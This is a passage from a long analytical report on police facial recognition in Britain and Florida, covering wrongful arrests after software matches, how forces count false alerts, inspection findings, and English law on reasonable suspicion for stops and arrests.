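The procedure in the London deployments at least included a human review before an arrest. In May 2025, The Washington Post reported that New Orleans police had spent about two years receiving live alerts from cameras run by Project NOLA, a private non-profit. An app sent possible matches directly to officers' phones. A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only to search for particular suspects in violent crimes, and trained examiners at a state centre were supposed to compare the images. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had suspended the alerts in April 2025 while she checked whether they complied with the law.

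Much as at Romford, officers in New Orleans received alerts on their phones, but there was no control room, so the officer who received an alert was its only reviewer. If the officer approached the wrong person and let them go, there would be no second judgement to show that the mistake was avoidable. The Post linked the cameras to dozens of arrests, but the number of people officers approached by mistake cannot be worked out from that count.

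### Alvi Choudhury and the second look

In a retrospective search in the UK, two people are supposed to check a match suggested by the software. According to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, a specially trained operator compares the faces first. If the operator confirms the match, an investigating officer reviews it and considers all the available evidence.

In January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, because software had matched his photograph to CCTV footage of the burglary. They held him for nearly ten hours and released him at two in the morning, according to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*.

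Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips and no facial hair, while he has a beard. He has an interest in stressing the differences, and a beard proves little, since a man can grow one. But police had his photograph on file only because they had mistakenly arrested him in 2021. If they took it then, it showed him at about 21, so the image the software matched may have looked more like the burglar than Choudhury did when police came to his door. An officer who met him in person had better evidence of his appearance than the search had used.

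The force denies that the arrest was unlawful. According to Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces*, it apologised for the distress but said that the arrest rested on the officers' "own visual assessment" after the match, and that racial profiling had not influenced it. The police offer this as proof that people, not software, made the decision. If the statement is accurate, officers checked the match themselves and still arrested the wrong person.

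The officers could learn little by comparing the two faces again. The software had chosen Choudhury from millions of photographs because he resembled the burglar, and the officers only confirmed the resemblance. In the experiments with labelled pairs, people needed less resemblance to judge two faces the same when they knew a computer had matched them. To test the match, the officers needed evidence that did not depend on his face, such as where he was on the day of the burglary. The published accounts mention no such evidence linking him to the crime.

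Choudhury is South Asian, as was the suspect. Eastern Eye reports that tests of the search software, which the German company Cognitec makes, found false positive rates of 5.5 per cent for Black faces, 4.0 per cent for Asian faces and 0.04 per cent for white faces. These rates apply only at certain settings, where about 40 in 1,000 searches for Asian suspects who were not on file would return a wrong candidate, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for white suspects.

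Human review reduces both numbers but does not remove the disparity. A reviewer who accepts 30 per cent of the wrong candidates, whatever their ethnicity, would pass 12 of the 40 Asian candidates and about one white candidate in every 8,000 searches, so the ratio would still be 100 to 1. To remove the disparity, she would have to be 100 times less likely to accept a wrong match for an Asian face than for a white one.

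According to Choudhury, the police admitted that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". An officer also told him that the force would not raise his case as part of its wider learning, because facial recognition was already under review at a strategic level. The officers who judged the faces may therefore hear little about why they were wrong. Choudhury is seeking damages from Thames Valley Police and Hampshire Constabulary, which covers the area where he lives.

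### What the inspectors found

Police leaders knew about the difference in error rates before Choudhury's arrest. In 2024, after tests by the National Physical Laboratory, they raised the threshold for searches of the Police National Database. This reduced both false and useful matches, and in November 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council lowered the threshold after feedback from forces. This left police relying on people to catch the extra false matches. An official document, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, expresses confidence that "established training, processes and operational practices protect the public from the identified bias" and says that ministers had asked for an inspection.

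In November 2026, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces, reported on retrospective facial recognition searches. It examined only these searches, so its findings do not apply directly to live facial recognition operators. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, its announcement of the results, describes the searches as a valuable tool when police use them appropriately. But some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a possible match through further enquiries.

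LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators did not know a result was intelligence, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that less experienced investigators were more likely to request a search, so those who used the software most readily were among the least likely to know its limits.

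Big Brother Watch states the finding more strongly, saying in its summary that some officers treated the scores as "entirely accurate" and made no follow-up enquiries. The passages that LBC quotes describe a different mistake, in which an officer may know that a score can be wrong but not that he needs other evidence before an arrest. Training on error rates would help officers who trust the scores too much, but those who misunderstand the rules need to learn what counts as evidence.

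Treating a similarity score as the chance of guilt would be a serious error. To work out that probability, an investigator would need to know how likely it was that the offender's photograph was on file, and how many innocent people on file looked as much like him. With about 19 million custody photographs to search, the software can often find a close likeness even when the offender has never been arrested.

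The Home Office surveyed 779 users of the Police National Database at about the same time. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of the officers were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 13 per cent of eligible users answered, and they were probably more interested in the subject than the rest, so the survey may understate how common the misunderstanding is.

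These findings undermine the claim that training and procedure make up for the software's bias. However, according to Biometric Update, the inspectors "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

### Three arrests in Florida

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a grocery-store car park and then learned that it was stolen. The sheriff's office searched for the seller's face using surveillance footage, and the software returned Jalil Richardson as an 85 per cent match. Police arrested Richardson, who spent more than 80 days in jail. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* describes evidence that investigators could have found. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville.

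Police arrested him anyway. He spent 33 days in custody in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges, and he says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume that facial recognition had decided the matter, but Reason could identify only one other step, a photo line-up that investigators showed to the witness and his brother.

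A line-up held after a facial recognition search largely repeats the software's choice, so it adds little independent evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, explains why in a lawsuit over another Jacksonville case. The software picks an innocent candidate because he resembles the offender. Officers then surround his photograph with pictures of people who resemble him, not the offender, so his face is likely to be the closest to the one the witness remembers.

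A line-up can be much weaker evidence when facial recognition has supplied the suspect, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that a witness picks out the real offender 60 per cent of the time, and picks an innocent suspect who looks no more like the offender than the others in the line-up 5 per cent of the time. She is then 12 times as likely to pick the suspect if he is guilty as if he is innocent. If the innocent suspect is instead the closest likeness in a database of millions, she might pick him 40 per cent of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.5. A second witness who saw the same offender would be drawn to the same face, so their agreement would add little evidence. Detroit's police acknowledged this problem in a 2024 settlement, which bars them from arresting someone solely on the basis of a line-up that directly follows a facial recognition search.

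The ACLU's lawsuit concerns Robert Dillon, whom police in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach arrested in August 2024. They were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's, and an investigator from the sheriff's office ran grainy surveillance images through facial recognition software for them. Dillon lived and worked 300 miles away. When a local television station asked about his case in 2025, the sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who sought an arrest based only on a facial recognition hit. His rule is sound, but a detective who adds a line-up can appear to follow it without learning anything new about the suspect.

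In the third Florida case, the software seems to have matched the face correctly, but a sex offender had used another man's photographs. He copied two from the man's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer who was posing online as a 13-year-old girl. The sheriff's office ran a facial recognition search and arrested the man in the photographs, a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them an infant. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports the allegation that the police relied on the match alone.

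Comparing the faces more carefully would not have prevented this arrest, because both sets of images showed the same man. The mistake was to assume that the person in a profile picture was the person sending the messages. Richardson's arrest may have involved a similar mistake. According to Biometric Update, the car's seller had used a fake identity card from Georgia, and a deputy compared the card with surveillance footage. It is unclear whose photograph was on the card.

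The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs the face database that Jacksonville and more than 200 other agencies use, says that its results are "never 'matches'" and that officers must investigate independently. When officers fail to do so, it calls this "a people problem". That description is fair but incomplete, and it suits the agency that supplies the software. A database of about 15 million police photographs and 25 million driving-licence photographs can return a similar-looking stranger for almost any blurred image, and the closer the resemblance, the less need a detective may feel to check.

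### How often it happens

The ACLU has identified at least 15 people, including Dillon and Richardson, whom American police have arrested since 2019 on the basis of bad facial recognition results. The true number could be higher, because people released within an hour may never have learned that software was involved, and people without a lawyer or a reporter may have had no way to make their cases known. Richardson and Dillon could point to homes hundreds of miles from the crime. A man arrested in his own town, with no time cards to show he was at work, could find it harder to prove the software wrong.

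Turning the ACLU's count of 15 cases into a rate would require the number of searches and the number of arrests that followed them. Even those figures would not show how well human review works, because a wrong candidate rejected by a reviewer leads to no imprisonment, lawsuit or news report. The same 15 cases could come from a review process that catches nearly every error across a very large number of searches, or from a poor one across far fewer.

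British police make more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year, and inspectors with access to the forces could describe the wrongful actions they found only as "a small number". One reason is that forces do not keep the records needed to count them. National rules require each force to audit 1 per cent of its search records. LBC reports that two of the 43 forces in England and Wales audited the correct number and ten audited more. The other 31 did not show they had met the requirement. Seven of those had no auditor, and two had auditors who could not access the database.

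In all the retrospective cases, the facts that could have cleared the suspect had nothing to do with his face. They included a home hundreds of miles from the crime, a record of hours worked and a public Facebook page from which anyone could copy a picture. Auditors could sample arrests that followed a facial recognition search and record what evidence officers had, other than the person's appearance, before they went to make each arrest. The share of arrests with no such evidence would be the first real measure of how often the human check added nothing to the software's match.

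## How human decisions shape the false-alert rates police publish

UK police forces publish how many alerts their LFR systems raise and how many of those alerts were false. The software cannot produce the second number because it raises every alert as a possible match. A person has to decide whether an alert was false, sometimes after checking a passport and sometimes after only comparing two pictures. The published rate therefore depends on what officers checked, what they concluded, and which of their conclusions the force counted.

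### What makes an alert true or false

Forces in England and Wales share definitions published in the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022). An alert is a "true alert" if someone determines the two images show the same person. It is a "false alert" if the operator decides they do not and nobody approaches the passer-by. If officers speak to the passer-by, the alert becomes a "confirmed true alert" or a "confirmed false alert", depending on whether that person is the one in the watchlist photograph. British Transport Police have copied these definitions almost word for word. The Met and Greater Manchester Police sort their alerts into four matching columns: true and false, each confirmed or unconfirmed.

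The table applies the definitions to what can happen after an alert.

| What happens | Category | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The operator rejects the alert and nobody approaches the person | False, unconfirmed | The person was on the watchlist |
| The operator accepts the alert and officers lose the person | True, unconfirmed | The person was a stranger |
| Officers stop someone who proves that he is somebody else | False, confirmed | Unlikely |
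| Officers stop someone who cannot prove who he is, and let him go | Whichever the officers believe | The officers guessed wrong |
| Officers find the listed person, but the courts have closed the case | True, confirmed | The police had no reason to look for him |
| Officers find the listed person, whom someone listed by mistake | True, confirmed | The police had no reason to look for him |

When an operator rejects a correct alert, the rule for rejected alerts counts it as the software's mistake. The invented reviewer received 1,000 alerts, 990 of them correct, and rejected 99 correct alerts and 7 false ones. Her force would add those 106 to the 3 that officers disproved in the street and publish 109 false alerts, although the software had made only 10 mistakes. If she had approved every alert without looking, officers would have disproved all 10 false ones in the street and the force would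 have published the right number. A force that wants a low published false-alert rate therefore has a reason to prefer operators who reject nothing.

The rule for people whom officers fail to find has the opposite effect. If the operator accepts an alert for someone who is not on the watchlist and officers never find that person, the alert counts as a success for the software.

The definitions also don't specify how officers establish who someone is. Nobody in the UK has to carry identity papers, so a flagged man may give a name, answer a few questions and walk on. Whether his alert is recorded as true or false then depends on whether the officer believed him.

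Mistakes in the watchlist also make alerts harder to classify. Under the College of Policing's test, an alert is true if the person is the one in the photograph, regardless of the name beside it. If someone has attached an innocent man's photograph to a wanted man's name, an alert on the innocent man is therefore true, but an officer who finds that his name does not match the entry might reasonably record it as false.

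### The London trials counted five ways

The 42 alerts that Fussey and Murray followed in 2018 and 2019 show how much the false-alert rate depends on the counting rule. Officers rejected 16 alerts, lost four people, and stopped 22. Of those stopped, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

| What counts as an error | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that an identity check proved wrong | 14 of 42 | 33% |
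| Stops of the wrong person | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Alerts that are false under the College's definitions | 30 of 42 | 71% |
| Alerts that no identity check proved right | 34 of 42 | 81% |
| The same, including the four alerts the researchers set aside | 38 of 46 | 83% |

The 33 per cent is a minimum, because it treats every unchecked alert as correct. The much-quoted 81 per cent is a maximum for the 42 alerts. The real figure was probably nearer the maximum, since some of the rejected matches paired people of different sexes or plainly different ages, but it was almost certainly below 81 per cent, because identity checks proved some rejected matches correct. The 64 per cent is the risk that a stop was mistaken, and it covers only matches that at least one officer had found convincing.

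The 71 per cent rate includes the 16 rejected alerts and the 14 that officers disproved, but treats the four lost people as true matches. Reviewers later decided that two of the four were probably not on the watchlist. Counting those two as false raises the rate to 76 per cent.

The last row comes from the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023), whose table of Met deployments lists eight true and 38 false matches for the same six days. The table includes a repeat alert on one person and three alerts that came before officers were in position to respond.

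The Met divided its errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Stakeholders split on London police use of public facial recognition*. This rate and the 81 per cent figure can both describe the same alerts, though journalists and politicians compared them as if one had to be wrong.

An out-of-date watchlist entry does not count as an error in any of these rates, although two of the eight correct matches seem to have come from one. Without those two, only six of the 42 alerts identified someone the police still wanted for the reason on the list. Fussey and Murray explain that officers had to extract each person's information from several databases and merge it by hand.

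Campaigners' totals depend on counting choices too. By May 2023, Big Brother Watch had counted 150 false matches among the Met's 175 matches since 2016, or 85 per cent. Of the 150, 95 came from one weekend, the Notting Hill Carnival of 2017. In the group's table, deployments from January 2022 onwards produced 16 true matches and three false ones, so by 2023 the 85 per cent mostly reflected software and settings the Met no longer used.

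The group also left out two days at Hull docks in June 2018. The Metropolitan Police (2019) stated in a reply to its questions that the system raised 66 alerts there, all correct and all on police staff whom the force had put on the watchlist as a test. Including them would cut the share of alerts that were false from 85 to 62 per cent. Leaving them out was fair, because alerts on planted staff show how well the software recognises a known face, not how often it finds someone the police are looking for.

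### Recent figures

The software has improved since the trials. False alerts outnumbered true ones across UK forces every year from 2017 to 2020, but the reverse has been true every year since 2022, according to Police Professional's *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*.

The Met's figures for the year to September 2025 come from its first annual report on LFR, which the force summarised in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). In November 2026 the force listed no later annual report among its LFR documents, so the figures in the 2026 row for London are totals from its table of individual deployments from 6 January to 16 October. The figures in the Manchester row are totals from Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026). Police in Western Australia and on Britain's railways also reported results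 in 2026.

| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 315,000 | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to October 2026 | 4,646,590 | 2,878 | 17 | 273,000 | 0.6% |
| Greater Manchester Police, October 2025 to July 2026 | about 678,000 | 263 | 2 | 339,000 | 0.8% |
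| Western Australia, 2026 | about 905,000 | 209 | 8 | 113,000 | 3.8% |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | over 500,000 | 100% |

The railway police have the lowest false-alert rate per face scanned and the highest per alert. In June, when the force had scanned 330,000 faces, Big Brother Watch called the figures "laughable" in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). That is an understandable judgement on whether the operation was worth running, but it is weak evidence about the software, because perhaps hardly anyone on the watchlist walked past the cameras.

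The Australian false-alert rate per alert is about eight times the Met's for 2024–25. For each face scanned, the software in Australia raised nearly three times as many false alerts as the Met's and about a third as many true ones. Only the difference in false alerts per face scanned reflects how often the system was wrong about people not on the watchlist.

Some forces have had too few alerts to give a reliable false-alert rate. Sussex Police, in southern England, called their system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts in three months, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Software that was wrong on one alert in 20 would still have about a 4 per cent chance of getting 61 right in a row. In Manchester, changing one verdict would alter the false-alert rate by half.

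Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether false alerts fall evenly across ethnic groups. Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts were of Black people, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, but that depends on the comparison. By a standard test, the imbalance is significant unless at least about 44 per cent of the people scanned were Black. About 13.5 per cent of Londoners were Black at the 2021 census, though the share is higher in several places where the Met puts its cameras. The force may have had another comparison in mind, such as the make-up of the watchlist.

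The tables also contain errors. The Metropolitan Police recorded 13 alerts at Catford, in south London, on 10 September, but counted 13 as true and one as false. It recorded seven alerts and four arrests at Bromley on 29 September, but no true or false alerts. It printed a false-alert rate of 0.00008 per cent for Uxbridge on 1 October, which was a hundred times too low. Greater Manchester Police printed a rate about ten times too high for 7 November 2025. These errors barely affect the totals, but they suggest that nobody checks the rows closely before publication.

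### The column with nothing in it

The Met's 2026 table has a column for false, unconfirmed alerts, where rejected alerts belong, and it is zero for every deployment. The Met recorded all 17 of its false alerts as confirmed. Greater Manchester's column is also all zeros, so the 3,141 alerts in the two cities include no recorded case of a reviewer rejecting an alert and officers taking no further action.

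This is hard to reconcile with experiments on how people match faces. Even the Sydney passport officers, whose task was easier, rejected 6 per cent of the photographs that showed the right person. At that rate, Met operators would have dismissed about 170 correct alerts by October 2026, and the force would have had to record them all as false and unconfirmed.

One explanation is that reviewers now approve almost every alert and leave officers in the street to settle any doubts. That would fit the "general expectation" in the Met's policy that officers will approach the person, and it would mean that review at the screen prevented no wrong stops in either city. The other explanation is that the forces use the columns differently from the College. They may call an alert "confirmed" after a second look at the images, or may not log rejected alerts as alerts.

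The Met's earlier figures give some support to the second explanation. In the year to September 2025, officers did not stop four of the 10 people falsely flagged. If the same proportion held in 2026, 17 engagements out of 17 would be very unlikely. Either officers have become much more willing to approach people, or "confirmed" does not mean that anyone spoke to them.

In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, Commissioner Sir Mark Rowley calls it crucial that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it. Readers cannot tell from the force's table whether that review has ever changed what happened to anyone.

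The neighbouring column, for true but unconfirmed alerts, holds 49 alerts in London and 11 in Manchester. In nearly half of the London deployments with such alerts, the Met listed fewer outcomes than alerts, and the difference is exactly the number of true but unconfirmed alerts. At Tottenham Court Road on 23 April, for instance, it counted 14 alerts, of which two were true but unconfirmed, and listed outcomes for 12. Officers presumably never reached the other two people. Big Brother Watch had described the practice in 2023, when its observers saw people set off alerts and walk on without being stopped, and found that the force had sometimes recorded the matches as true.

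Most of the 60 alerts were probably true, since officers who stop someone seldom find that the software was wrong. Even if all 49 in London were false, the Met's false alerts would have risen from 17 to 66, or from 0.6 to 2.3 per cent of all alerts. That is nearly four times the published rate, but still far below any rate recorded in the trials.

The Met made 1,496 arrests after its 2,878 alerts, and custody staff take fingerprints, which settle most doubts about identity. The force also counts about 1,300 other alerts as confirmed true although nobody was arrested. Many of these must concern people who were complying with court conditions and whom officers could easily identify, since a registered offender has little to gain by pretending to be someone else. But the force does not publish how officers confirmed identity in each case. If they were wrong about one in 50 of these alerts, the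 Met's false alerts would total about 43.

### The claim that nobody was arrested

When the Met published its annual report in October 2025, it said that nobody had been arrested "on the back of a false alert". Officers spoke to six of the 10 people wrongly flagged, each for less than five minutes. In April 2026 the Commissioner repeated the claim and gave a total of 12 false alerts "last year". The High Court gave the same total for January to 10 October 2025. Unless the system raised no false alerts in the last 12 weeks of the year, the Commissioner's total covered only part of it.

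The Met's claim of no wrongful arrests is probably accurate as the Met uses the words. Officers can usually find out within minutes that they have stopped the wrong person, and then they have no reason to make an arrest. But the claim establishes little, because officers stopped only eight people after the 12 false alerts. Even if nearly one in three such stops led to a wrongful arrest, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in eight stops. The counts also exclude the February 2024 stop in which officers threatened to arrest Shaun Thompson, because both began later.

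The wording excludes the mistakes most likely to lead to an arrest, because an identity check can clear a stranger mistaken for someone on the watchlist but not a person whom an investigator added to it by mistake. If an investigator added the roofer by mistake, his case counts as a true alert and a success.

An arrest after a false alert can also be justified, as when officers in the trials found that someone wrongly matched was wanted for something else. A count of arrests after false alerts would include that person but miss a man who was wrongly on the watchlist, so it is a poor measure of harm.

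The outcomes of the arrests would be more informative. Since the start of 2024, the Metropolitan Police have made more than 2,100 LFR arrests, and more than 1,400 people have been charged or cautioned. The remaining 700 or so are not all mistaken arrests. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that 549 of the people arrested in the year to September 2025 were wanted by the courts. Many of them would already have faced charges. Other cases were presumably still open. But the 700 would also include anyone police arrested because of a mistaken entry and then released. The Met could find these people by recording why each case ended without a charge.

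### The case for counting by face

Police have good reasons to divide false alerts by faces scanned. The resulting rate shows how likely the cameras are to mistakenly flag a passer-by, which is what most passers-by would want to know. It also follows the international standard for testing these systems. Most importantly, it does not depend on how many wanted people happen to walk past, which matters to anyone choosing between two programs or setting the threshold. If a force moved its van from Brixton to a quiet suburb, it would find fewer people on its list, and a larger share of its alerts would be false even though the software was no worse.

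The Met's results are good on this measure. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that tests in which volunteers walked past the cameras had suggested one false alert in 6,000 faces at a threshold of 0.6, and none at 0.64. One in 6,000 would have meant about 520 false alerts in the year to September 2025, and the Met counted 10. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on LFR for the Met and nationally, told the same publication that the method was now "precise, efficient and effective". She also acknowledged that UK forces know its accuracy in the street mainly from their own experience, which means from officers' counts.

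At one false alert in 273,000 faces, a person who walked past a camera every working day for 40 years would have about a 3 per cent chance of ever being wrongly flagged. This is an average, and the risk varies widely between people. A man whose brother is on the watchlist may set off an alert every time he passes, while most other people never will.

The false-alert rate can stay very low even when most alerts are false, because it is a share of all the faces scanned. According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), it should be 0.1 per cent or less in most deployments. The Met's 2,077 alerts in the year to September 2025 came to 0.066 per cent of the faces scanned, so the force would have met that standard even if every alert had been false. Big Brother Watch reports that at Oxford Circus in February 2020 the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, seven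 of them false. The false-alert rate was still only 0.081 per cent.

The number of faces used to calculate the false-alert rate is also imprecise. The Met labels it an estimate, and a shop worker who passes the van four times in a day may be counted four times.

An officer deciding whether to trust an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false, as does anyone judging how a flagged person should be treated. Neither rate shows whether a stop was worthwhile. After the annual report came out, Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. The figures support this, since 962 arrests followed 2,077 alerts. Better face matching would not change this, because it depends on whom the police choose to look for.

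British Transport Police's policy makes a more useful distinction between a "System" false-alert rate, which covers everything the software raises, and an "Operational" rate, which covers only the alerts left after the operator has dismissed those she thinks are wrong. Publishing both would show how many false alerts the operator removes. In the invented deployment with 100,000 passers-by, the software raised 80 false alerts and the operator let 24 through, which gives rates of 0.08 and 0.024 per cent. Dividing the second by the first shows that she accepted 30 per cent of the false alerts. Any correct alert she dismissed would be counted as false, which would inflate the System rate and distort this result. British Transport Police have only one alert to report, so they cannot yet use the calculation.

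### What a complete record would hold

Outsiders could check these rates if forces kept, and published in some form, the following facts about every alert:

- the time, the similarity score, and whether the alert was a planted test
- the operator's decision, when she made it, and whether officers had already set off
- the engagement officer's decision, if it differed from the operator's
- whether officers reached the person, and how long they kept them
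- how officers established identity, whether by a document, fingerprints, a database check or the person's word
- the outcome, and whether the watchlist entry later proved out of date or mistaken

Forces already collect much of this. British Transport Police, for example, require whoever reviews an alert to record the decision in the LFR software. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), an official table of deployments at the port of Holyhead, has separate columns for incorrect alerts and incorrect interventions. Readers can see whether a mistaken alert led officers to approach someone, which the Met's columns do not reliably show. Holyhead had only a handful of alerts that month, so the format has hardly been used.

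If police published a line for every alert, a reader who knew that a neighbour had been stopped in Catford one afternoon could look up why. Monthly totals for each combination of decisions would avoid that and still show how many alerts operators rejected, how many people officers stopped anyway, and how many identities were based on someone's word.

Of the items listed, counting alerts caused by mistaken watchlist entries as errors would take the most work. A mistaken entry is usually discovered in a custody suite, a solicitor's office or a courtroom, days or weeks after the deployment team has closed its log. Someone would have to send the correction back and reclassify an alert recorded as true.

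## Whether an alert gives police legal grounds to stop or arrest someone

An officer who arrests a man after an alert relies on the claims that the police have reason to suspect the person on the watchlist and that the man is that person. The police may have strong grounds for the listing, such as a witness, a fingerprint or a court warrant, but at first their only evidence for the match is that two faces look alike.

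The chance that a person flagged by an alert committed the offence is roughly the chance that the match is correct multiplied by the chance that the person on the watchlist is guilty. Suppose the police are 80 per cent sure that a man on the watchlist committed a robbery. If 99.4 per cent of alerts are correct, as the Met's count for 2026 suggests, the chance that the flagged passer-by is the robber is still about 80 per cent. In the London trials, identity checks confirmed only eight of 42 matches. If the other 34 were wrong, the chance falls to about 15 per cent, although the evidence against the man on the watchlist is the same.

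An accurate match doesn't correct a mistake in the listing. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, describes how police in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021 on a Maryland warrant that named her, after a facial recognition search had wrongly linked her to bank fraud. Her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

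### What the reason for listing allows

The Met's watchlists include people the police have no power to arrest. The table shows the main categories in the Met's policy, as Holgate and Farbey list them, and what officers could do if the match were certain.

| Why the person is listed | What officers may do if the match is right |
|---|---|
| Suspected of an offence | Arrest, if there are reasonable grounds for the suspicion and an arrest is necessary |
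| Wanted by a court on a warrant | Arrest under the warrant |
| Subject to a court order | Nothing compulsory, unless there are signs of a breach |
| Sought for questioning under terrorism law at a port | Question and briefly detain, with no need for suspicion |
| Missing, vulnerable or a victim of serious crime | Talk to the person |

An alert on someone on the watchlist because of a court order gives officers a reason to check what he is doing. The registered offender stopped near Denmark Hill could be arrested because he had a young girl with him. If he had been alone, even a perfect match would not have justified an arrest. A missing adult has usually committed no offence and may not want to be found. Officers have separate powers to protect a child in danger or a person in a mental health crisis, but these depend on the danger rather than the alert.

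Even for suspects, the Met's policy sets different standards for inclusion on a watchlist. For ordinary offences at a crime hotspot, it requires reasonable grounds to suspect the person, but for a serious crime that has already happened, its wording requires only that the Met suspects them. An arresting officer needs reasonable grounds in both cases, so she cannot assume that everyone on the list meets that standard.

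Computer Weekly reports a broader criticism by Fussey, Davies and Innes, who call the suspicion that watchlists create "bureaucratic" because people are listed under general criteria such as having a police record. An investigator would normally start from evidence linking a person to a particular crime. The criticism applies more to people under court orders than to people wanted on a warrant. It also applied more to the Met's policy before September 2024 than to the present one, because the earlier policy, according to Big Brother Watch, let the force list the "associates" of other people on a watchlist.

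### What counts as reasonable suspicion

Parliament has passed no law specifically on police facial recognition (Ball, 2026, *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*). Whether an alert gives police grounds to stop or arrest someone therefore depends on the general law of police powers, most of which is in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE).

The leading case on reasonable suspicion is *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), in which an officer had arrested a man after a briefing by a superior. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the officer must actually suspect the person, and that what she knows must give a reasonable observer grounds to suspect him too. Her information can be second-hand and can turn out to be false, but an order to arrest someone, without reasons, is not enough.

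To make an arrest, an engagement officer has to know, at least in outline, what the person on the watchlist is supposed to have done, and she has to suspect that this is the person. An LFR operator who only radios "arrest the man in the red jacket" has therefore not given her enough grounds for an arrest. The Home Office insists that engagement officers decide for themselves, which follows from the same rule.

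In *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire* (2001), the Court of Appeal accepted that a warning on the Police National Computer could give an arresting officer reasonable grounds, even if the officer did not know the reason for it. The court added that an entry might not be enough if there was no urgency and the officer had time to enquire further. A label such as "wanted for robbery" on an officer's handset is similar to that entry, but it is evidence only of why the person was listed. *Hough* does not settle how sure the officer must be that the passer-by is that person.

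English courts have not set a minimum probability for reasonable suspicion, but they have accepted low ones. Lord Devlin described suspicion as a state of mind in which one could say "I suspect but I cannot prove". In *Cumming v Chief Constable of Northumbria* (2003), police had arrested six council employees who could have tampered with a CCTV tape, although probably only one had. The Court of Appeal found the arrests lawful. If one chance in six (about 17 per cent) can be enough, the 15 per cent from the London trials is just below a level the court accepted, and an alert that is right 99 times in 100 is far above it. *Cumming* should not be read as a formula, though, since the police had investigated and narrowed the suspects to a small group.

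### From a question to an arrest

An officer needs no legal grounds to ask a question, so she can always respond to an alert by approaching the person and asking his name. He may decline to answer and walk away. In *Rice v Connolly* (1966), the High Court held that a man who refused to tell officers his full name and address had not obstructed them, because he had no legal duty to answer.

If a person flagged by an alert walks on, an officer cannot hold them merely to find out who they are. In *Wood v DPP* (2008), police were looking for a man called Fraser, and an officer took hold of someone who fitted the description to check whether he was Fraser. The High Court treated this as an assault because the officer had restrained the man without arresting him, and it made no difference that an arrest might have been justified. This is probably the closest English authority on what happens after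 an alert. Under it, officers who surround a flagged person and tell them to wait need a specific power to do so.

Under section 1 of PACE, an officer may detain someone for a search if she has reasonable grounds to suspect that she will find stolen goods, a weapon or certain other prohibited articles. Separate laws cover drugs and firearms. The suspicion has to concern what the person is carrying now. An alert on a man wanted for a burglary last year gives no grounds to suspect that he is carrying any of these things, however certain the match. Recent intelligence in his listing that he carries a knife would change that. The code of practice on searches also forbids officers to detain someone to look for grounds to search them.

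Under section 24, officers may arrest someone without a warrant only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect the person of an offence and reasonable grounds to believe that the arrest is necessary, for instance to learn the person's name, prevent injury or allow a prompt investigation. An arrest based on mistaken identity can still be lawful if the mistake was reasonable.

A warrant gives officers less protection against a mistake of this kind. It authorises them to arrest the person it names, and old cases suggest that using it to arrest someone else is false imprisonment, even if the mistake is reasonable. Although a warrant is among the strongest reasons for putting someone on a watchlist, an officer who arrests a lookalike would have to rely on section 24 and show reasonable suspicion of an offence.

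### Fingerprints in the street

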